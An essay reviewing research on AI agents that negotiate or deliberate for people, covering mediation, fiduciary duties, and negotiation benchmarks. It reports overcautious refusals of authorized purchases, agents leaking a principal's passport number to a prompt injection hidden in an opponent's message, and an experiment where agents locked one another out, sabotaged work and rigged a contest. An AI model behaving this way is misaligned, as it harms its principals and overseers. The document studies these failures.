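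A system can produce several statements instead of choosing one. Revel and Pénigaud describe a method for this called generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023. If five statements are to represent 100 people, the method aims to ensure that no group of 20 people would all prefer the same other statement to all five. This gives sizeable minorities a statement of their own, but it doesn't settle what to do when the group has to make one decision.

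Revel and Pénigaud think some summaries are better than others. A good one changes when people's opinions change, helps people understand themselves as a group, and remains open to challenge. They compare such summaries to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route. They think people should use AI summaries to inform public discussion, but not to make binding decisions. Otherwise, someone could silence opponents by claiming to know exactly what the people wanted.

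This is a strong argument against treating any AI statement as humanity's reflective values. It applies to deliberative polls too, since a different briefing or list of options might have produced different considered opinions. But some disputes need a binding answer. The truck will either use the street or go round, and a summary that leaves the question open in practice favours whatever happens by default. In such cases, people should choose the rule openly and be able to revise it.

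### One mediator or rival advocates

The Habermas Machine helps people agree on a written statement, but personal agents would often have to negotiate the terms of a deal. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an AI mediator in a negotiation. They call it an information fiduciary, meaning a third party that both sides can trust with confidential information because it must not use that information against them.

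In the experiment, 344 American adults, recruited online, negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. Participants bargained for themselves by text. In the control group, any deal they reached was final. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed each person privately for about three minutes and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

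Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Participants in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and thought the agreement was fairer. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, but other terms changed, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every proposal contained terms like these, compared with only 16% of the treatment group's original agreements.

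The timing helps explain why people were willing to share information. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide the urgency while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely mention it, and the seller may want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred. Suppliers recommended that location 42% of the time before the auction, and the winning suppliers recommended it 94% of the time afterward.

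Older negotiation software was much less successful at improving deals that people had already reached. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, 163 pairs had agreed to a deal that could have been better for both sides, and only 21 of them ended up with a better one. The older systems often relied on preferences that people had stated before bargaining, but some people said theirs had since changed. People also had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas the language model interviewed people after they had reached a deal and wrote the new proposal.

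The study measured whether participants accepted a common text and how satisfied they were with it. It didn't measure changes in values or factual beliefs, and the scenario didn't require anyone to change them. Yang and Nyarko treat the high acceptance rate as evidence that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. That is plausible, but people sometimes accept proposals that don't benefit them, particularly after being told in the instructions that an AI will look for "win-win improvements". The control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention interviewees received. The stakes were small, with a maximum bonus of $3.

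The results suggest that rival personal agents could first settle the matters on which their principals' interests conflict, and a mediator could then look for changes that help both sides. In the truck example, the household and the firm might agree on a fee of £2.50. The firm could then tell the mediator that it doesn't care what time the truck comes, and the household could say that its child is at school until three. The mediator would propose morning deliveries at the same fee.

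This arrangement wouldn't correct an unfair first deal. If the firm had used its power to get a very low fee, that deal would become the new disagreement point, and the firm could reject anything that left it worse off. A mediator designed to find fair terms from the start could do more for the household, but both sides would then have a reason to mislead it.

Skilled agents might also prepare for the mediator's arrival. The firm's agent could leave morning deliveries out of the first deal, then pretend they were costly and ask for something in return. The participants in the experiment knew that an AI would look for improvements, but they had little time for such tactics and little money to gain from them. The study shows that people who negotiate only for themselves can miss terms that both sides are happy to accept. It compared people who had a mediator with people who had none, so it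 can't show whether one mediator does better than two AI advocates.

### Agents that deliberate for absent people

The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion for them, propose statements for the whole group and rank other agents' statements. A voting rule picks the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

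By the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents. Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents had written from their notes with opinions they had written after interviewing users about the topic. On a textual similarity score, where a higher number means the opinions are more alike, those written from notes averaged 0.745 and those written after topic interviews averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user's involvement began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

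The apparent convergence in the agents' opinions can't show that the users' values or beliefs had changed, because the users hadn't taken part. More likely, the language models gave their usual answers when they had too little information about their users' views. Agents that people ran on other systems produced equally similar opinions, so the problem probably isn't confined to one model. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and similar wording doesn't prove that an agent has misrepresented anyone.

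The voting procedure can also make support look firmer than it is. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking until that participant's agent returns. This is a reasonable way to keep a discussion open, but the winning statement may depend partly on rankings that the site filled in and that neither the users nor their agents have considered.

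Low and colleagues expected agents with longer notes to write more distinctive opinions, but found no sign of this. If anything, longer notes went with slightly more similar opinions. Asking people what they thought about the question under discussion seemed to work better than knowing more about them in general.

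## Tests of whether personal agents serve the people they represent

The agents on the Habermolt website wrote much the same opinions for different people when they knew little about them. A personal agent that knows exactly what its principal wants can still serve them badly, by giving away a secret, going beyond its instructions or favouring the company that built it. Researchers have begun to test for these failures, mostly in shopping and haggling, where a bad result is easier to recognise than in politics or ethics.

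### What an agent owes its principal

Lawyers, brokers and estate agents have long bargained for other people, and courts hold them to duties that developers could apply to software. *AI loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, is an early argument for doing so. Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) cites it alongside later work in favour of designing AI agents as fiduciaries, which must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own.

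Liu's own test is based on five duties from American agency law. Suppose Nadia asks an agent to sell her bicycle. She will take no less than $80, wants the agent to check with her before accepting anything under $100, and doesn't want buyers to know she is moving abroad on Friday.

- *Loyalty*: the agent must not sell for less than $80.
- *Obedience*: it must ask Nadia before accepting $90.
- *Confidentiality*: it must not reveal the $80 limit or the move.
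- *Candour*: it must not claim that the tyres are new if they are old.
- *Diligence*: it must keep trying if a buyer bluffs that $70 is a final offer.

All five concern what Nadia has asked for. An agent could meet all of them and still sell a bicycle that she will badly miss, so tests of this kind measure loyalty to a person's present wishes rather than to their reflective values.

### The company that supplies the agent

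Nadia's agent will probably run on a company's model, inside a company's app, and those companies have interests of their own. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, uses Amazon as its main example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon added it to Alexa for Shopping, which recommends purchases using a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data. This gives shoppers more choice and convenience, but it also gives Amazon data about purchases from its competitors, and Amazon has a reason to steer people towards its advertisers.

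The brief contains no evidence that the agent steers anyone. But users would have trouble finding out, because Amazon doesn't tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. A traveller would have similar trouble noticing that an agent booked an expensive hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer a commission, since the traveller never sees the cheaper, better-reviewed hotel down the road.

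For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, though they would require it. They would also forbid companies from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. Companies would need informed consent to use an agent's data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and explicit consent before an agent took certain high-stakes actions. These duties would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because an AI agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

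Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that American courts would impose such duties under existing law, so they want Congress to legislate, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. Senator Mark Warner's proposed bill, still a discussion draft, would bar agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

Bargaining adds a further problem, because one company may supply the agents on both sides. Suppose the delivery firm pays a supplier £50,000 a year for its agents, while the household with the asthmatic child uses the same supplier's free version. The supplier has more to lose by disappointing the firm. Giving the better model to the paying customer might have much the same effect as sabotaging the household's agent.

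Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the companies accepted a duty of loyalty, and all left users with much of the risk of relying on the AI's output. Paying for a better subscription generally didn't change this.

Software companies that serve law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because a lawyer who shared a client's secrets with an ordinary outside company might lose the legal privilege that protects them. Greenwood takes this as evidence that companies choose their consumer terms and could write them differently. The difference between consumer and law-firm terms already matters in court. In 2026 an American federal judge held that privilege did not cover material that a criminal defendant had produced on his own initiative with the public version of Claude. A court might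 therefore be able to obtain secrets that a personal agent keeps from the other bargainer.

Some limits on an agent's loyalty may be reasonable. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has been asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of opposing agents. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. An agent that deals fairly with opponents will sometimes get its user a worse price. That seems acceptable if the user knows the agent must deal fairly and opposing agents follow the same rule, as is the case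 with the rules that bind lawyers.

### Testing an agent against a contract

Greenwood's report, commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, proposes that companies offering agents write specific duties into a contract and let anyone test whether the agents fulfill them. Instead of a vague duty of loyalty, the contract might require an agent to disclose any payment from a seller that influenced its recommendation.

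In the test, a model receives the contract and a file of the user's authorizations, such as spending limits, approved sellers and how much it may do without asking. It then responds to 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Seven simple programs check specific requirements, including whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction. A language model then judges whether the agent's response as a whole was how a fiduciary should have acted.

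Greenwood ran the test in April 2026 on GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old OpenAI model. The model offered a chance to confirm in all 47 scenarios. The judge passed 33 of its 40 responses to the consumer scenarios (82.5%) and all 7 of its responses to the business ones. The model also had a perfect record on conflicts of interest, but only three scenarios tested for them.

Some of the failures came from too much caution. The model refused requests it had permission to carry out, citing doubts about its authority that nothing in the scenario justified. Such an agent might refuse to buy a £20 train ticket for someone who had authorized it to spend £50. Greenwood describes this as a tension between the duty to act and the duty to stay within bounds. Human assistants often face the same tension.

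The results suggest that even a weak model will mostly follow clear, explicitly stated duties. They provide little evidence about conflicts with suppliers, both because few scenarios were relevant and because the model's contract required loyalty. A company that wanted its agent to favour business partners would give it different instructions or train the preference into it, and a test of this kind would detect that only if it were run on the agent as sold.

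### When the other side uses pressure

Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, adds an opponent that bargains hard against the agent, which Greenwood's scenarios lacked. It has 252 situations, such as refund requests, medical bills, rental deposits and private sales. In most, the agent faces an institution, and in the rest it faces another person's agent. The agent knows when it must ask for approval, its principal's limit, and several private facts, some of them tempting to mention. It has ten turns to reach a deal.

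The principal and the opponent are both scripted. The opponent has a secret maximum offer and moves part of the way towards it each time the agent refuses. The maximum rises if the agent produces the right evidence, such as a receipt, or takes the complaint to a higher level where one exists. But if the agent reveals the least its principal would accept, the opponent offers exactly that and won't raise its offer again. Because the script is fixed, every model faces the same opponent, and Liu can measure how much the principal loses when an agent carelessly reveals that minimum.

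Each situation comes in seven versions, one with a cooperative opponent and six with an opponent that applies some kind of pressure. Liu counts a negotiation as a *faithful success* if the agent reaches a deal within the principal's limits when one is possible, walks away when none is, and commits no breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The table gives the average across 17 models.

| What the opponent does | Faithful success |
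|---|---|
| Cooperates | 38% |
| Starts very low and concedes slowly | 30% |
| Claims that its offer is final | 29% |
| Fishes for private information | 35% |
| Invents a deadline | 37% |
| Invents a rule that caps its offer | 38% |
| Hides an instruction to the agent in a message | 25% |

Hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, did the most damage. Depending on the model, agents obeyed them in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. In one case, the opponent's message included a supposed compliance check requiring the customer's passport number and home address, and Google's Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Invented deadlines and rules made almost no difference.

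The models' rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, with Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B scoring highest. A simple program that followed sensible rules scored 92%, but Liu had an unfair advantage in writing it because he knew how the test named sensitive documents.

Reaching a deal was poor evidence of loyalty. Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach, and even the best model had a breach in 18% of its agreements. The agents were much better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. In one dispute, an internet company had offered a credit of $140. The best model replied that its client would settle for $165, but would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The company then settled at $145. The agent had respected its client's limit, but by revealing it had given up any chance of a larger credit.

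To estimate how much revealing the principal's limit worsens the deal, Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the opening messages of two models. On a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get, this lowered the result by about 0.3 in cases where the models had not otherwise revealed the limit and reached a deal both with and without the added sentence. The loss might be smaller against real opponents, since Liu cites evidence that current language models often fail to take advantage of a limit they know about.

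In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements that agents reached after that, 15% fell short of the new limit, and most of these would have satisfied the old one. This mistake is worrying for people who are still working out what they want, because they need an agent that notices when their views change, and here it happened even though the principal had stated the change outright.

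Liu tried several remedies on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Giving it a checklist of its duties had no significant effect. A stricter set of instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell too. Software that blocked unauthorized commitments removed nearly all unauthorized agreements, but it didn't read the agent's messages, so the agent still revealed secrets.

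Anyone can download the 17 models Liu tested. The largest has 120 billion parameters, and Liu switched off extended reasoning where possible. The strongest commercial models may do far better, but a household that can't afford a subscription might well rely on a model like the ones tested, while its opponent might use a stronger one.

### Project Deal

Scripted principals can't report whether they like what they got. In December 2025, Anthropic tested personal agents by having them trade its employees' real belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market like the classified-advertising site Craigslist, except that Claude did all the buying and selling.

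Claude interviewed each of the 69 participating employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. One employee had asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout its haggling.

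Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't learn which market was real until they had answered a survey. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

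Anthropic compared items that sold in more than one market and estimated that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

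People were randomly assigned a model, but the agents chose their own deals. If Opus was also better at finding promising deals, the price estimates may overstate its skill at haggling, though the people it represented benefited either way.

Nash's theory assumed that both sides bargain equally well. Project Deal shows that when they don't, the person with the better agent can get a larger share, even though nobody's values or rights have changed. If better agents cost more, people with more money gain another way to influence the outcome.

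The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the overall results they got in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. If people had no preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. But 17 out of 28 is also about what we would expect if 60% of people preferred Opus, so the rankings are weak evidence that participants couldn't tell the difference.

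Anthropic concludes that people with inferior agents might not realise they are losing out. That seems likely outside the experiment. The participants saw the results from all four markets before they answered the survey, but someone who sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't normally find out that a different agent would have got $65.

Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect. One employee wanted to seem nice to colleagues, while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The model an agent ran on mattered more than its instructions, and participants couldn't choose the model.

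The agents made a few odd mistakes. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said that it had been busy moving into a new place and now had an interesting chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. These made-up details did no harm, but an agent that made up details in an insurance claim would breach the duty of candour.

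Most of the volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were already well disposed to the idea, since they had chosen to let their employer's product trade with their colleagues. The test also included no agents that were trying to cheat.

### How well an agent knows its principal

The second snowboard suggests that the agent understood its principal's tastes well but lacked an important fact. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) directly measured how well agents understood their principals' tastes. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score the agents against those rankings.

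The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their principals did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat. Comparing the agents' score with that of a ranking by general popularity would help show how much they had learned about each individual. Having people rank the books again a month later would help show the best match that could be expected of any agent.

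Errors of this size can spoil a bargain even between perfectly loyal agents. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes its principal would prefer the other person's book, and each has an independent 61% chance of being right. Both people gain in about 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. The agents could improve on this by trading only when they felt confident, but a swap that both consider a Pareto improvement will still often not be one. Anthropic found that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented.

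Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and unsentimental did slightly better, while some more cooperative agents deliberately accepted less suitable books so that everyone would get one. Some principals would be pleased by that and others would feel let down. One employee in Project Deal had asked for an agent that would help colleagues, but an agent that is equally generous without being asked is giving away something that belongs to its principal.

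An average of 61% may also hide differences between people. The average would be the same if agents scored 72% for half the participants and 50% for the other half. Agents for the second half would then have no useful information about those participants' tastes, and whoever traded with these agents would probably get the better deal.

All the participants in both projects worked for one company, so neither project can show whether agents understand some parts of society better than others. Results may be unequal, since Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that agents' performance depended on their users' demographic characteristics and on how those users wrote their instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these findings are somewhat in tension with its own. A better interview might help groups that do worse because they give less effective instructions, but groups that the model understands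 less well may need an agent with different training.

### From snowboards to considered values

Anthropic could score the agents in Project Swap because the participants had supplied the right answers. A test of reflective values would have no such answers to score against. Ruth, who lives beside the poultry farm, can tell her agent that she minds the smell, but not what she would think about hens after a year of study. Nobody can check the agent's prediction of that unless she does the studying.

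Haggling over household goods is also an unusually forgiving task. People generally know whether they want a bicycle and what they would pay for it, and a mistake costs a few dollars. Failure is therefore more informative than success. An agent that reveals its principal's limit over a $145 credit will presumably do the same in a dispute over a new building. But an agent that gets an excellent price for a bicycle hasn't shown that it can represent someone's views about euthanasia or the treatment of animals, where the person may be undecided and any answer depends on which arguments they have heard. One more interview question would have fixed the problem with the snowboard, whereas asking Ruth more questions about hens might change her opinion of them.

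Deliberative polls offer a partial way round this. Before the weekend of deliberation, an agent could interview each participant and predict their views at the end, and researchers could compare the predictions with the participants' actual answers. The test would need to score predictions for individuals, because getting the group right is much easier. At America in One Room, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. An agent that predicted everyone would keep their original view would have been wrong about at least 39% of the Republicans, and one that predicted nobody would support the policy by the end would have been wrong about 40%. To do much better, an agent would have to predict which people would change their minds.

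Success would still show only that an agent can predict how one weekend with a particular set of briefings and fellow participants affects someone's opinions. Many participants later returned to their old opinions, so even a perfect prediction of their views on Sunday evening would have been wrong about the views they ended up holding.

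## Simulated negotiations among AI agents

In a simulation, researchers can invent the principals and specify what each one wants. They then have AI agents negotiate thousands of times and calculate how good each deal was. Project Deal couldn't be this precise, because nobody knew exactly what the employees' belongings were worth to them. But a simulated agent starts with a finished list of wants, which real people don't have.

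### Agents with private interests

The simplest test is whether agents find a trade that helps both sides. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent got two points for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, and the other got the reverse. Each agent gets 150 points if they split both goods equally, and 200 if each takes all of the good it prefers.

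Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout. When the agents talked freely, the software recorded a deal in 90% of trials with the smaller model and 93% with the larger one. The true figure for the smaller model was probably about 97%, because the software missed two agreements and counted them as failures. But the deals achieved only about 75% of the possible points, roughly what an even split would give. Making agents state their offers in a fixed format raised the agreement rate to 100% and the larger model's score to 84%, but the smaller model's score barely improved. The agents seem to have settled for something that looked fair without finding out which good the other side preferred.

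The same models took part in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The item was worth 90 to one agent, and 65 and 40 to its rivals. The agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions with each model. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while the smaller model did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

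These errors were harmless only because any bid above 65 won at the same price. Against a rival who bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item for 5 more than it was worth. Llama 4 Scout's perfect record is also weak evidence about its honesty in ordinary bargaining, where an agent can often get a better deal by misstating a value.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over a harder problem, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a retailer have ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The retailer knows whether demand will be high or low, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium in which each side does the best it can, given what it has learned from the other's offers.

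In the main comparison, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time, and their deals achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. They took about three rounds, compared with an average of 1.25 in equilibrium. Each extra round reduced a deal's value by 10% for the most patient parties and 60% for the least patient. After this reduction, the agents kept 66% of the possible profit, compared with 96% in equilibrium. The reduction is rather artificial, since a round between AI agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe it as a stress test.

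More worryingly, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. A simple profit check would catch these mistakes in a supply chain, but no such check exists for a principal who cares about hens or neighbourhood character.

The division of the profit depended on which company made the agents. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the retailer's share averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. More capable models didn't always get a larger share. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. The principals' interests were the same throughout, so a benchmark that specifies how the profit should be divided could match at most one of these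 results.

Instructions mattered even more. The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation that their design produced in the sides' shares. A company could tell its agent to bargain as if waiting cost nothing, whatever waiting cost the company.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) uses a stricter standard, measuring how often a deal comes within 5% of the greatest possible joint gain across 160 buying and selling tasks. A Claude model did so 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's results were both this efficient and reasonably even. For a fully efficient deal, "reasonably even" meant that the worse-off side got at least 28% of the gain. Agents can therefore be very good at reaching agreement but still usually miss deals close to the best possible.

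### Training agents to settle conflicts of values

People who disagree about values may have no price to haggle over. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a language model to resolve such conflicts by arguing with a copy of itself. The training works as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes 1,100 dilemmas. They range from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to how to handle a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.
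2. It also writes 25 pairs of opposed personas. For example, one persona decides strictly from data and the other follows emotion.
3. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, each take one persona from a pair and discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns. Only one copy learns from the exchange.
4. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the two have agreed on a single workable plan.
5. If they have, the learning copy writes up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. The score measures "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they haven't agreed, the score is zero.
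6. The model produces eight dialogues for each dilemma. Training then makes it more likely to write dialogues like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write ones like the rest.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues then tested the model on 100 new conflicts, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's resolution to the original model's in 57% to 63% of these comparisons, and to that of a version trained on collective agency without negotiation in 68% to 73%. But on open-ended questions with no conflict to resolve, the trained model lost to that version more often than it won.

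The results show that training can make a model better at producing settlements that another model rates highly. It is less clear that these are good compromises, because the training penalizes every failure to agree. Suppose seven of eight dialogues end in agreement and score 4, while the eighth ends without a deal and scores 0. The average is 3.5, so each success is 0.5 above it and the failure is 3.5 below. The failure therefore has seven times the weight of any one success in training, even if the agent in that dialogue was right to refuse.

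The agents also had a lot in common before they began. Both had instructions to increase collective agency and to take the other's objective into account. Many of the personas differ more in working style, such as speed against precision or seriousness against fun, than in moral values, and people who differ in these ways can still want the same outcome. The untrained model's 91% agreement rate also suggests that many of the conflicts were fairly easy to resolve.

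One published example shows how a settlement can avoid the conflict it is supposed to resolve. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona prioritises confidentiality and the other prioritises justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, and claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client may refuse, and the personas disagree about what should happen in that case. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for promising too much.

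Anantaprayoon and colleagues accept that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They suggest measuring how well each solution meets both agents' objectives. That would be a much better test, because an agent that gives up its principal's main concern in the first turn scores very well on speed and agreement.

### Negotiations with more than two parties

A negotiation in which every party has a known minimum shows how misleading the agreement rate can be. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects on behalf of organisations such as a company, a ministry and local communities. Each project had five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible packages. Each agent privately scored the options and had a minimum total below which it was better off without a deal. A package passed if four of the five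 parties accepted it.

One party secretly wanted the talks to fail but couldn't block a package alone. Every game included at least one package that met all four honest parties' minimums, yet the agents often failed to agree, and many of the deals they reached were bad for someone. The table covers 200 games per model, before Sarker and colleagues added anything to help the agents judge one another.

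| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Deals that a party accepted below its own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without extended reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |

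The model that agreed most often was also the worst at protecting the parties it represented, so anyone choosing by agreement rate alone would have picked the wrong model. DeepSeek's result shows that agents can agree often and still protect their parties well.

Gemini and Grok with reasoning had the opposite problem. Two of the four honest agents were told to bargain hard, and they rejected 72% to 81% of the proposals that met their own minimum. One turned down a package worth 77 points to it, hoping to get 92. When an honest agent held out like this, its vote and the saboteur's were enough to defeat a package that all four honest agents could have accepted.

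Sarker and colleagues then had the agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game. The agents usually identified the saboteur within five games, but they mostly failed to act on this information, and agreement didn't increase significantly. Explicit advice on how to use the ratings increased Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points over having no ratings, while Gemini benefited less.

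Groups of agents can also settle on the wrong answer because they don't share what they know. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents in the groups had no reason to hide anything, so agents with rival principals might do worse.

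In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, they disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs to shut down one another's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. With two older models, most runs ended by force or without a settlement.

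In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest language win. One agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them. That was better than sabotage, but two of the three users lost what they had asked for through a contest they had never approved. A personal agent with the authority to make such a promise could trade away almost anything its user wants to avoid conflict with other agents.

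Albayaydh and Zhao also tested a task in which three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded. The researchers suspect that their strict message format caused some of the failures, but they kept no transcripts, so they can't check. The result is very weak evidence about whether three agents can bargain.

### Keeping disagreement alive

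If every agent runs on the same model, their agreement may come mainly from the model rather than from their principals. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested this with simulated policy debates. Three agents each argued for a different option. Seven others read the debate and separately ranked the options, each from an assigned point of view such as security, simplicity or risk tolerance. These seven voted without bargaining, which makes it easier to see whether they kept their different values.

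Sela ran 120 debates, half about child welfare and half about housing. In some, every agent ran on the same small model, Mistral 7B. In the others, the seven voters ran on seven different models of similar size. Sela measured how concentrated the voters' first choices were, on a scale from 14% when the seven votes split 3–2–2 to 100% when they were unanimous. Using different models lowered the average from 71% to 46% for child welfare and from 46% to 23% for housing.

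The winning policies also changed. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 housing debates. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, and the other 5 were ties. A city that consulted only the single-model system might have concluded that people with very different values all wanted public housing.

This is good evidence that a shared model can produce false agreement. It is weaker evidence that using several models represents people's values more accurately, because each model also has its own habits. Three of the seven voters were assigned the same value, security, but ran on different models. One consistently favoured established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Some of the new disagreement, like the earlier agreement, therefore came from the models rather than the assigned values.

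Sela also matched each point of view with a model that seemed to suit it, so it is impossible to tell how much each vote reflected the assigned value and how much the model. Rotating the models among the points of view would separate the two effects. Repeating the one-model debates with each of the seven models would show whether Mistral was unusually uniform.

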